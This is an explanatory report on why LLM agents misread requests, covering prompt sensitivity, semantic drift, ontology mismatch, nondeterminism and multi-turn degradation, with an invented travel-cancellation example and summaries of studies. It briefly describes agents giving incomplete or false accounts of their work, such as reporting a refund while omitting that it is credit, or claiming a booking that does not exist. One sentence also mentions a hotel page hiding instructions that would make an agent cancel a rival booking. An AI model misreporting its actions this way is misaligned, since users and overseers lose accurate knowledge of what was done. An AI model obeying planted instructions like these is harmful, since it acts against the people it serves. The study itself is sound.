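# How LLM agents misread what they are asked: rewording, drift of meaning, and mismatched concepts

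## How a request reaches an LLM agent and becomes an action

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is such a model run in a loop: it reads text, chooses an action such as a database search or a payment, reads the result, and repeats until it has finished the task or something stops it. People use ordinary language to give agents work in software development, customer service, research and travel booking. Agents often pass parts of that work to tools and other agents, also in ordinary language. Some of the meaning can be lost each time work is handed over, even without an attacker or a conventional software bug.

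The programmer Simon Willison defines an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Engineers argued for years over what counts as an agent, but Willison thinks enough people may now accept this definition. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a post by Claude's developer Anthropic, uses nearly the same words.

### The loop

The model in an LLM agent only writes text, while the software around it, called the harness, assembles what the model reads and runs the tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation as text, and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model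 gives a final answer or the cycle reaches some limit.

A sample program in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* runs the loop once. The model writes a call to a tool named get_weather with the argument "San Francisco, CA", the program returns a reading of 15 degrees Celsius, and the model turns the reading into a sentence for the user. The model never has access to the program that fetched the temperature, only to a description of the tool beforehand and the result afterwards.

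### One request, followed through

In an invented example, a traveller uses a travel company's agent, which has booked her flights to Lisbon, a hotel room and an airport transfer. Early in the conversation, she writes that the hotel must stay booked whatever happens, because her brother will use the room. About twenty messages later, her plans change and she writes, "Cancel my trip and get back what you can."

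That sentence already leaves out part of what she means. She wants the flights and the transfer cancelled, the room kept, and the money refunded to her bank card. She relies on the agent to connect the request with what she wrote about the hotel, and to understand "trip" and "get back" the way she does.

The harness places her sentence at the end of a much longer text, after the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the agent), the tool descriptions, and the earlier messages and tool results. All of this has to fit into the context window, the amount of text the model can read at one time. When a conversation outgrows the window, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that compaction that removes too much can lose "subtle but critical context" whose importance only becomes clear later. A remark about a brother and a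 hotel room is likely to be lost this way.

The model learns what a tool does from its schema: a name, a description and a list of parameters. The travel company's tool for cancellations might have this one:

```
name:         cancel_booking
description:  Cancels a booking and starts any refund due.
parameters:   booking_id (text)
```

In the company's database, a "trip" is a record that groups everything the traveller booked, including the hotel. This trip is TR-208. cancel_booking accepts either a booking number or a trip number, and if it gets a trip number, it cancels every booking in that trip. The engineer who wrote the code knows this, but it isn't in the tool's description.

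The agent might act as an orchestrator, an agent that splits up a task, and delegate the cancellation to a sub-agent in a written brief: "Cancel trip TR-208 and obtain the largest possible refund." In Anthropic's agent software, a sub-agent starts with a fresh context and receives only the brief from the orchestrator, unless the orchestrator deliberately copies the conversation into it. The code editor Cursor seems to have a similar limit, judging by the reply to a complaint from Nikolay_Kolev in *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*. The brief here omits the condition about the hotel, so a sub-agent that starts with a fresh context never receives it.

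The sub-agent calls cancel_booking with TR-208. The schema can guarantee that the call includes a booking_id and that the value is text, but no format check can catch a well-formed booking number that covers too much. The tool returns a line of text giving the status as cancelled, the refund as 640 and the form as credit. The sub-agent condenses this into a final message, which is all the orchestrator receives and may condense again. The traveller reads, "I have cancelled your trip and got €640 back," which omits that the refund is credit.

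Her brother has no room, and the €640 is travel credit, but she couldn't learn either fact from the final message. This is why Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent can say it has booked a flight even if the database contains no reservation.

### Three ways to lose the hotel

Three kinds of failure could each have produced that run.

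Prompt sensitivity is a change in an agent's behaviour caused by a change in wording or format that doesn't alter the meaning. For example, the traveller could have made the same request by writing "Please call off my trip and recover whatever you can". If the agent looks up each booking before acting on one wording, but cancels the whole record at once on the other, it is sensitive to the prompt. "Get me a full refund" asks for something else, so a different response to it would be correct and not a sign of prompt sensitivity.

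Semantic drift is a growing gap between what someone first asked for and what the agent is now working towards or has produced. The traveller's request, "Keep the hotel, cancel the rest", becomes "customer wants to cancel, maximum refund" in a summary, and then "cancel trip TR-208" in a brief. Each version accurately restates the one before it, apart from one omission. An agent following the last version would cancel the hotel that the traveller had asked to keep.

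Ontology mismatch can occur even when the wording of a request stays the same. The person and the agent sort things into different categories, or differ on which things they count as the same. The traveller uses "trip" to mean her own journey, which no longer includes her brother's hotel room, but the agent uses it to mean whatever the database groups under TR-208. Likewise, she uses "get back" to mean getting money, but the agent counts credit as a refund.

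Underspecification is similar to this last failure. A request is underspecified when it leaves open a detail that the right result depends on, such as whether the traveller would accept a lower refund to get it in cash. If asked, she would probably agree that she had not mentioned this, whereas with an ontology mismatch she would insist that she had been perfectly clear.

The cancelled hotel alone does not show which failure occurred, but changing one thing at a time can help identify it. If the agent keeps the room far more often under one of two equivalent wordings, the wording is affecting its decision. If it keeps the room when the condition is repeated right beside the request, the condition had probably lost influence or been dropped before the agent acted. If the agent has the condition in front of it and still offers credit as money back, its categories don't match the user's. Real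 cases combine these failures, as this example does.

"Interface layer" is a convenient name for all the points where a task passes as text between people, models and tools. It is not a settled taxonomy, and other researchers divide the subject differently. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent failures by where they appear in a run: in reasoning, in control flow (such as stopping too early or repeating steps) or in action. Under this scheme, the lost hotel counts as "insufficient context" if the condition was missing from the model's input, and as "context miss" if it was there but the model overlooked it. The scheme has no separate category for ontology mismatch.

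This report covers failures that occur even though everyone is trying to communicate. Attacks are a separate subject because they deliberately exploit the same dependence on text. For example, a hotel's web page could contain hidden instructions meant to make the agent cancel a booking at a rival hotel.

### Why the same request can end differently

An agent can behave differently on exactly the same input, which complicates any comparison of two wordings. This variation begins with how a model produces text. At each step the model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws one token according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The software divides each score by the temperature T before the conversion to probabilities.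 Two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1 have about 69% and 31% at T = 0.5, and about 98% and 2% at T = 0.1. At temperature zero the software always takes the top token, so in theory the same input always gives the same output.

In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He at the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. One user's output therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. He asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero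 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

That difference is harmless in a chatbot, but an agent builds on its own earlier text, so a small difference can lead to a different tool call, result and plan. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software problems, using three models and two harnesses. Scores from single passes over the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points within the same configuration. Setting the temperature to zero delayed divergence but did not prevent it. For one model, the median point at which two runs diverged moved from token 5 to token 56, but the model's average score in one harness fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. The setting is also not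 always available, since reasoning models don't let users choose a temperature, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes.

In the coding study, two runs at temperature zero on the same problem in Django, a web framework, produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the problem. The pair shows that one run per wording is poor evidence of prompt sensitivity, but Bjarnason and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and it cannot prove that the phrase alone decided the outcome.

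The agent's surroundings also add variation. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) includes randomness from the environment and from the user's side of the conversation. The hardware budget matters too. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on one benchmark differed by 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-resourced set-ups.

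### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe what repeated runs achieve. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for simulated customer service, is the chance that all k succeed. If a single run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

If an agent succeeds on 80% of runs, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) is about 99.97%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is about 33%. Pass@5 matters to a programmer who can test five attempts and keep the one that works, but pass^5 matters to the traveller, because a wrong cancellation counts even if the next attempt would have been right.

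The formulas hold for a single task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, accordingly computes its figures task by task and only then averages them. Putting a benchmark's average into the formula can mislead badly, because some tasks succeed nearly always and others nearly never:

| Case | Average per run | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
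| Every task at 80% | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Half the tasks at 100%, half at 60% | 80% | 99.5% | 54% |
| DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, as measured by Bjarnason and colleagues | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| The formula applied to that average | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |

In practice researchers do not know p, so they have to estimate pass^k from recorded runs. If c of n runs succeed, the usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. Ten runs with eight successes contain 252 groups of five, of which 56 are entirely successful, so the estimate is 22%. If p were really 80%, the true value would be 33%, so an estimate from ten runs can be far off. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the condition that earlier attempts must leave the outside world as it was for later ones. Researchers can restore a hotel booking between test runs, but in real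 use the room may have gone to someone else before the agent tries again.

### Lowering a rate and removing a class

Suppose the agent wrongly cancels the hotel in 20 of 100 runs, and a better model reduces this to 1 in 1,000. The same request can still lead to the same mistake, and a company that handles 100,000 such requests can expect about 100 wrongly cancelled rooms.

Removing a class of failure means changing the system so that this kind of failure cannot happen under stated conditions. Thinking Machines did this for the batch problem by rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests in a separate test. The fix covers only variation at temperature zero on a given combination of hardware and software. It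 doesn't prevent other failures, so an agent that misreads "trip" would still misread it, but in the same way every time.

Test results alone cannot establish that a class of failure is gone. If 300 independent runs produce no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the class is gone also requires an argument about the mechanism. In the hotel example, the company could place a lock on the booking that the cancellation code checks, so that no text from the model could cancel the room while the lock was in place. But if the model sets the lock after reading the traveller's message, the result again depends on how the model interprets that message.

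## Why rewording a request changes what the model does

A travel agent would treat "Cancel my trip" and "Call off my trip" as the same request, but a language model receives two different sequences of tokens, and everything it does next starts from those tokens. The model's internal states reflect what the text is about, but they also keep traces of its wording, and these can change which token the model chooses next.

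### How a small shift becomes a different action

Suppose the traveller's agent has read her request and only two continuations are likely. One looks up each booking in the trip, and the other calls cancel_booking at once. If the look-up's score is higher by d, its probability at temperature 1 is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A rewording usually changes d slightly, because the model learned its scores from texts in which "cancel" and "call off" appear alongside different words. Whether the change matters depends on how close the two options were. The table shows the effect of a rewording that reduces the look-up's lead by 0.4.

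| Lead before | Probability before | Lead after | Probability after | Choice at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | −0.2 | 45% | Flips to cancelling at once |
| 3.0 | 95% | 2.6 | 93% | Stays with the look-up |

At temperature zero, the model picks the most probable option, so a shift in probabilities caused by rewording changes the output only if it changes which option ranks first. Lowering the temperature therefore does not protect against rewording, and it makes the effect larger when two options are close.

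The agent's later steps then build on its first action. Suppose the hotel room stays booked in 95% of runs that begin with a look-up and 30% of those that begin with a cancellation. If look-ups fall from 55% to 45% of runs, the overall chance that the room stays booked falls from about 66% to 59%. If a rewording moves the agent from always starting with a look-up to always starting with a cancellation, that chance falls from 95% to 30%, even though the agent is as competent as before at every later step.

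In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, how many heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) a molecule has, and gave it a program that could count them. Under four of five wordings, the model called the program and answered correctly. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, the model began counting in prose, used up its token budget without calling the program, and answered incorrectly. When the researchers included the program's output in the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five wordings. It could use the count once it had it, but the wording affected whether it called the program.

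*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) gathers earlier findings that a model's predictions also vary with the prompt's formatting, the choice and order of its worked examples, and where the relevant information appears in it.

### What researchers see inside the model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. They treat the model as a function of its internal state h, a long list of numbers that represents the prompt at a given layer of the network. Let two prompts with the same meaning have the states h₀ and h₁, and let π(y | h) be the probability of a next token y. To a first approximation,

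|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

The first factor on the right measures how steeply the token's log probability changes as the state changes, and the second is the distance between the two states. If the model mapped two prompts with the same meaning to nearby states, the right-hand side would be small and the prompts would have to get nearly the same output.

Liu and Chu found the opposite in eleven small models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the internal states for equivalent prompts grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, the states for pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers. When they forced the states for two equivalent prompts to match at a chosen layer, prompt sensitivity fell.

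This is decent evidence that the internal states for equivalent prompts stay apart in these models, but it doesn't fully explain the effect. A large upper bound on the difference in output doesn't show that the outputs differ. The approximation is good only for small distances, and the distances grow. Internal states also tend to get longer from layer to layer, so the raw distance between two of them could rise even if their directions stayed the same. And we would expect two runs to become more alike after their states are made identical halfway through. A simpler result from the same work doesn't depend on any of this. In nine of the eleven models, the template around a question explained more of the variation in next-token scores than the question itself did.

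*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on one counting instruction in five phrasings. The right answer was 10. Two phrasings produced 10, two produced 8, and the original produced 14. The researchers also decoded the highest-scoring number from the model's state just before one of its late layers. That number was 10 under both the original phrasing and a "how many" phrasing, but the model wrote 14 in the first case and 10 in the second. So wording can affect whether a model outputs the right answer even when that answer can be decoded from its internal state.

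Models are more sensitive to rewording on some requests than on others, and this can be partly predicted from their internal states before they write anything. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) gave models physics problems, each worded four ways, and trained a simple classifier on the internal states to predict which problems were sensitive. Given one sensitive and one stable problem, the classifier ranked the sensitive one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 65% for a classifier that saw only the text. Sensitive problems were often the hard ones, but the figure was still 74% after the researchers controlled for difficulty.

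### Four reasons for a different result

When a changed prompt produces a changed result, prompt sensitivity is only one possible reason.

If the new prompt is a true paraphrase, the same results are acceptable as before, so a change in behaviour is a fault if it is larger than chance variation would explain.

But the new prompt may also ask for something slightly different. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), agents worked on tasks they could not complete. Two versions of the prompt offered the same seven actions, but one also told the agent to stop if the tests were logically flawed. Fable, Anthropic's model, usually escalated to a human and then stopped, but it shifted towards stopping directly when given this new instruction. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a checklist for excluding such cases: prompt variants should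 share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning requested and the scoring method.

Results can vary between runs even when the request is identical. In the coding agent example, two runs matched for 93 tokens and then diverged.

Finally, the model may perform equally well under both prompts while the grader accepts only one answer format. A program that checks for the single letter "B" may reject "The answer is (B)", and a rewording that makes the model's answers wordier will then appear to reduce its ability.

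### Separating wording from chance

A hypothetical test of the travel agent shows how to tell these apart. In each run, the tester restores all the bookings, then gives the agent the same earlier conversation, including the message about the brother, followed by one of four wordings of the cancellation request. A run succeeds if the database ends up with the flights and the transfer cancelled and the room still booked, however the agent words its final message.

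| Wording | Successes in 10 runs | Successes in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| "Cancel my trip and get back what you can." | 9 | 46 |
| "Please call off my trip and recover whatever you can." | 9 | 44 |
| "I want to cancel my trip. Get back what you can." | 9 | 45 |
| "Could you cancel my trip and get back what you can?" | 7 | 33 |

The polite question is 20 percentage points behind after ten runs of each wording, but that gap is too small to count as a finding. If every wording had the same true success rate of 85%, the success rate measured over ten runs would have a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 10), or about 11 points. The best and worst of four such measured rates would then differ by about 23 points on average through luck alone.

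Across 50 runs of each of the four wordings, 168 of 200 runs succeed. If wording made no difference, each wording should have about 42 successes and 8 failures. The chi-squared test squares each deviation from these expected counts, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. The successes contribute (4² + 2² + 3² + 9²) / 42 and the failures contribute the same sum divided by 8, for a total of about 16.4. With four wordings, chance alone produces a value that large in roughly one in a thousand tests.

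The variance of the four observed success rates is about 0.0147, of which chance accounts for about 0.0025. The remaining 0.012 gives the size of the effect, a standard deviation of 11 percentage points between wordings. A tester can check the estimate for chance by running the first wording in four separate batches of fifty and seeing how much the success rates vary. Mixing the order of the runs also helps, so that a busy hour on the server doesn't affect only one wording.

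The statistics don't show whether the wordings mean the same thing. Most people would take "Could you cancel my trip?" as a request to cancel, so the agent's poor results on that wording count as prompt sensitivity. If the fourth wording had been "Could I cancel my trip, and what would I get back?", a careful agent would have given information and cancelled nothing. The result also holds for only one trip. Results vary between tasks as well as between runs, so *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance due to the choice of questions from the variance due to sampling the answers.

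Published studies often lack the repeated runs needed to separate prompt effects from chance. *Brittlebench* (2026) used one run per question and prompt version, so it presents the share of variance it assigns to prompts as an upper bound. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures chance with ten runs of one wording, and prompt effects with 30 variants at temperature zero. That setting reduces chance in the second measurement but, as the Feynman answers showed, does not always remove it. How much the lack of repeated runs matters depends on what is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of answers and repeated sampling for 11%. For fluency, prompts accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%, so a comparison of two prompts on fluency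 with one run each would mostly reflect chance.

*Read and Ignore* (2026) ran each combination of model, setting and wording ten times. The agents had no assigned task, and the researchers recorded what they did. With the prompt "Do whatever you would like to do", agents built on Llama-3.1-8B produced some kind of artifact in 38 of 40 runs across four settings. With "No task has been assigned to you", they did so in 17 of 40, and the rate was lower in every setting. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, but the difference in meaning between the prompts might. The first invites the agent to do something, while the second only states that it has no task, so the lower rate may be a reasonable response to a different message.

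### The early measurements

Much of the concern about prompt sensitivity goes back to *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of a prompt: capitalization, spacing, line breaks, the marks between a label and its text, and the numbering of options. The wording of the instruction and worked examples stayed the same, so it is hard to argue that the meaning had changed. They tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

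They measured the performance spread, which is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. In one task, accuracy rose from 4% to 83% when the researchers removed the colons after "passage" and "answer". Larger models, more worked examples and training on instructions did not eliminate the spread. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, and LLaMA-2-70B had a median of 17. The figures for 10 and 320 formats aren't comparable, because trying more formats can widen the spread but never narrow it.

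A prompt format that helped one model could hurt another, and small steps from a poor format towards a good one didn't improve accuracy steadily. When Sclar and colleagues changed a format twice in succession, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, the proportion expected if the three accuracies were in random order. But a classifier given LLaMA-2-7B's internal state just before its answer could tell which of ten formats the prompt had used, with at least 98% accuracy on every task they analysed.

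In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied changes in wording rather than formatting. They had GPT-3.5 write about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions, then checked by hand whether each one was valid. Around 10% failed the check on one benchmark and 16% on another. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks using the valid paraphrases and a smaller set written by people, for a total of about 6.5 million instances.

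The ranking of the models depended heavily on how the instruction was paraphrased. In 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases, two valid instructions produced rankings that disagreed more than they agreed. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another. Changing a single word could hurt one model and help a closely related one: replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised Flan-T5-XL's by 46. GPT-3.5 was right 81% of the time when asked to create a "word" without a given letter, but 42% when asked for a "term". The exact sizes of these effects should be treated with some caution, because these examples are the most striking of a great many comparisons and a task about letters has only 26 to ask about.

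Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that a developer who will embed a model behind one fixed instruction needs its best score over many paraphrases, while anyone who wants to know how it performs under varied phrasing needs its average score. These can differ widely. On a rhyming task, for example, Falcon-7B scored 74% with its best instruction and 17% on average. Users of an agent write their own requests, so the average is more relevant to them, and the worst case may be even more relevant.

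### Is it a flaw or an artifact?

Both studies used automatic scoring that could be sensitive to the form of an answer. Sclar and colleagues checked which permitted answer the model rated most probable, or whether its output began with the expected words. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on two of their three benchmarks. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from such scoring methods rather than from the models.

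In one study, researchers ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the answers both by conventional rules and with a second language model. This second model was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and judged whether the two answers meant the same. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points under the conventional scoring and 0.5 under the judge. On the same questions, the average rank correlation between templates for four open models (1 means the templates ranked the models identically) rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Human annotators largely agreed with the judge. On mathematics problems, a rule-based checker that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the language model's.

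This is a convincing objection to the large spreads in benchmark scores, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski independently confirmed part of it. When they read the model's answer from a marked answer line instead of from the probabilities of the first token, the median effect of wording on the gap between two models fell from 25 points to 5 on questions about graphs (networks of nodes and links). The same change made almost no difference on questions about molecules and music, so the artifact doesn't account for all of the wording effect.

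A stable average can also hide unstable answers. If a model answers questions 1 to 80 of a 100-question test correctly under one wording and questions 21 to 100 under another, it scores 80% both times but disagrees with itself on 40 questions. In Hua and colleagues' human annotations, all 12 templates led to the same verdict for 73% of the sampled questions. For the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the share was 48%. Requiring all 12 templates to agree is strict, and some of the flips may be run-to-run variation. But the flips matter more than the average to someone who sends an agent a single request, because she gets only one answer.

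### When the outcome is the grade

Some tests of agents check the final state of a database or a simulated house, for example whether a hotel room has been cancelled. The agent's wording does not affect the score in these tests, so a synonym cannot be marked as an error. Hua and colleagues tested only models that answer questions, so their argument applies to agents mainly where researchers still compare text, as in tests that compare each tool call with a single reference call. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski mention earlier work in which tool calls matched the reference calls less well after requests were rephrased, mostly because parameter values differed. Some of those values may have been as good as the reference values.

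Their own experiment let the models call real programs and counted the calls. Six open models answered questions in five domains under five wordings. For two models a and b, let D(w) be the difference between their accuracies under wording w. The wording spread of the pair is then

S = max D(w) − min D(w).

On molecule questions, the median spread was 0.17 when the models had to call the tool themselves and 0.02 when the researchers put the tool's report into the prompt. The difference came almost entirely from whether the models made the call. A model's accuracy under a wording is

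accuracy = a₀ + c · (a₁ − a₀),

where c is the share of questions on which it calls a tool, and a₁ and a₀ are its accuracies with and without a call. On molecules a₁ was between 97% and 100% under every wording. But c varied, for Qwen3-8B by 43 percentage points from one wording to another. Chance was a minor factor. In three of the cells that the researchers ran twice, up to 7% of individual answers changed, but no pair's spread moved by more than 0.02.

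One of the wordings, though, asked the model to give only the answer, and it reduced tool calls the most. This could be read as a paraphrase or as an instruction to do nothing except answer. The distinction matters for Llama-3.1-8B, whose call frequency on graph questions varied by 69 points across wordings, but by only 9 after the researchers removed the clauses about output. Removing them changed little for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, so for those models the effect does seem to come from wording that leaves the task unchanged. When the researchers declared the tools through the model's own tool-calling format instead of describing them in plain text, all three models tested this way called the tool on every question about molecules. But on questions about financial tables, where the tools returned only intermediate values, Mistral-Small-24B used that format and still called tools on 28% to 90%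 of questions, depending on the wording.

*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how rewording affects outcomes. Its agents work in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household, where they open drawers and move objects. The researchers took 226 instructions, such as putting a book on a side table, and produced 6,554 rewordings of 29 types. Every agent did worse on the rewordings, losing between 21% and 52% of its original success rate. The agent that did best on the original instructions was a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training on these tasks, and its success rate fell from 95.8% to 61.8%. Mistral-Small-24B, which had no such training, fell from 80.7% to 63.8%.

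Synonyms for objects caused most of the drop in performance. When the instruction said "novel" and the simulation said "book", agents with extra training often walked past the book. Shown the full list of objects, the 7-billion-parameter models matched synonym to label nearly 80% of the time, yet they typically completed fewer than 20% of the tasks worded that way, so ignorance of the synonyms was not the cause. Kim and colleagues then added a small program that replaced the synonym with the simulation's own label once it seemed clear which object was meant. With no change to the agents themselves, the trained ones gained between 17.5 and 49.1 percentage points on these tasks, which is strong evidence that the wording itself had caused the failures.

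Some of the loss comes from ambiguity in the reworded requests rather than sensitivity to form alone. If an agent is asked for a "novel" and has seen only a "book", an unopened drawer might still hold something labelled "novel", so it may be sensible to keep looking. Some of the rewordings are also not clearly paraphrases. "Is the book in the sidetable yet?" could be a request for action or only a question. Among the rewordings that kept the object's name, phrasings like this and hints caused the largest losses.

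Indirect phrasing also causes trouble for email assistants. *Lost in the Request* (2026) varied the style and dialect of requests to these agents and found indirect requests the most consistently harmful. The agents mostly failed by leaving out actions they should have taken. Other evidence suggests that wording matters less. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cite a simulated benchmark in which paraphrased requests were among the disturbances that tool-using agents withstood best. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 coding agents on 500 tasks and found that the same model in two harnesses with different system prompts reached the same outcome on 85% to 93% of tasks. The prompt also had less influence on more capable models. The remaining 7% to 15% is best read as an upper limit on the prompt's effect, since the harnesses differ in more than their prompts and repeated runs of a single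 agent also disagree.

The controlled experiments on agents used models that were small or old by late 2026, with at most 24 billion parameters in the household tests and 72 billion in the tool tests, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the strongest agents. Even among these models, size alone did not reliably predict how much wording mattered. In the Qwen3 series, the two smallest models called the molecule tool more or less often depending on the wording, while those with 14 billion parameters or more called it under almost every wording. But Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the previous generation, varied more than any of them. When asked for the answer alone, it called the tool on at most 3% of questions, compared with at least 61% under every other wording.

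## How intent is lost when a request arrives over several turns

People often spread a request over several messages. The traveller might write "Cancel my trip", then "Get back what you can", and only then "My brother still needs the hotel room". By the third message, the agent has all the information a single complete message would have contained. But the conversation also includes the agent's replies to the first two messages, and perhaps the result of a cancellation.

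*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same tasks either in one message or spread over several. The models scored 39% lower on average when the information was spread over several messages.

### Cutting an instruction into shards

One of the tasks is a school maths problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. He loses 8 an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. Laban and colleagues cut the problem into five pieces, or shards, which in slightly shortened form are:

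1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60 in total.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

A model that answers after the fourth shard will probably answer 3 hours, which is correct given the information so far. The fifth shard makes that answer wrong, and the model has to discard it.

To make the shards, a language model split each instruction and reworded the parts. The first shard always states the overall goal, and the others have to make sense in any order. To check whether information had been lost, the researchers ran each instruction in its original form, as a list of shards, and as a shuffled list, ten times each. They dropped an instruction if either list scored below 80% of the original's score, and two researchers reviewed the rest by hand.

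Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the shards, and on each turn it picks at most one that fits the conversation and rephrases it. The model under test is told which tools or database tables it can use, but not that more information will follow. The software extracts and scores each complete answer. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out, and the model is judged on its best answer.

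The experiment has five conditions:

| Condition | How the information arrives |
|---|---|
| FULL | The original instruction in one message |
| CONCAT | All the shards as a bulleted list in one message |
| SHARDED | At most one new shard per message |
| RECAP | As in SHARDED, plus a last message that repeats every shard |
| SNOWBALL | Each message adds a shard and repeats all the earlier ones |

CONCAT keeps the wording of the shards but puts them all in a single turn. If a model does well on CONCAT and badly on SHARDED, the rewording can't be the reason for the worse result.

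The main experiment compared FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED on 15 models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, tool calls, solutions to maths problems, captions for tables, and summaries of sets of documents. With about 100 instructions per task and ten runs of each, the experiment produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

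### How far the scores fell

Every model scored lower on SHARDED than on FULL in every task it attempted, except Command-A on table captions, where the scores were nearly equal (27.9 on SHARDED and 27.7 on FULL). CONCAT scores averaged about 95% of FULL scores, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The 95% figure applies only to the instructions the researchers kept, after dropping those that lost much in list form.

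The table gives some of the scores, with FULL first and SHARDED second.

| Model | Python functions | Tool calls | Maths problems | Share of FULL kept, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.4 → 21.7 | 82.9 → 45.5 | 63.9 → 37.4 | 62.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 → 65.6 | 95.4 → 33.3 | 85.4 → 70.0 | 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 → 72.6 | 94.7 → 62.9 | 91.7 → 70.7 | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 → 68.1 | 97.8 → 36.3 | 90.2 → 64.3 | 64.5% |

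The stronger models lost about as large a share of their scores as the weakest one, partly because they started with higher scores. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%, so extra computation before each reply did not help by itself.

Of the six tasks, the tool-call task is the closest to an agent's work, but its scoring is generous because a wrong call has no consequences in the simulation. The software marks the call as wrong and the conversation continues. In real use, if the traveller's agent calls cancel_booking after her first message, she loses the hotel room before she mentions her brother.

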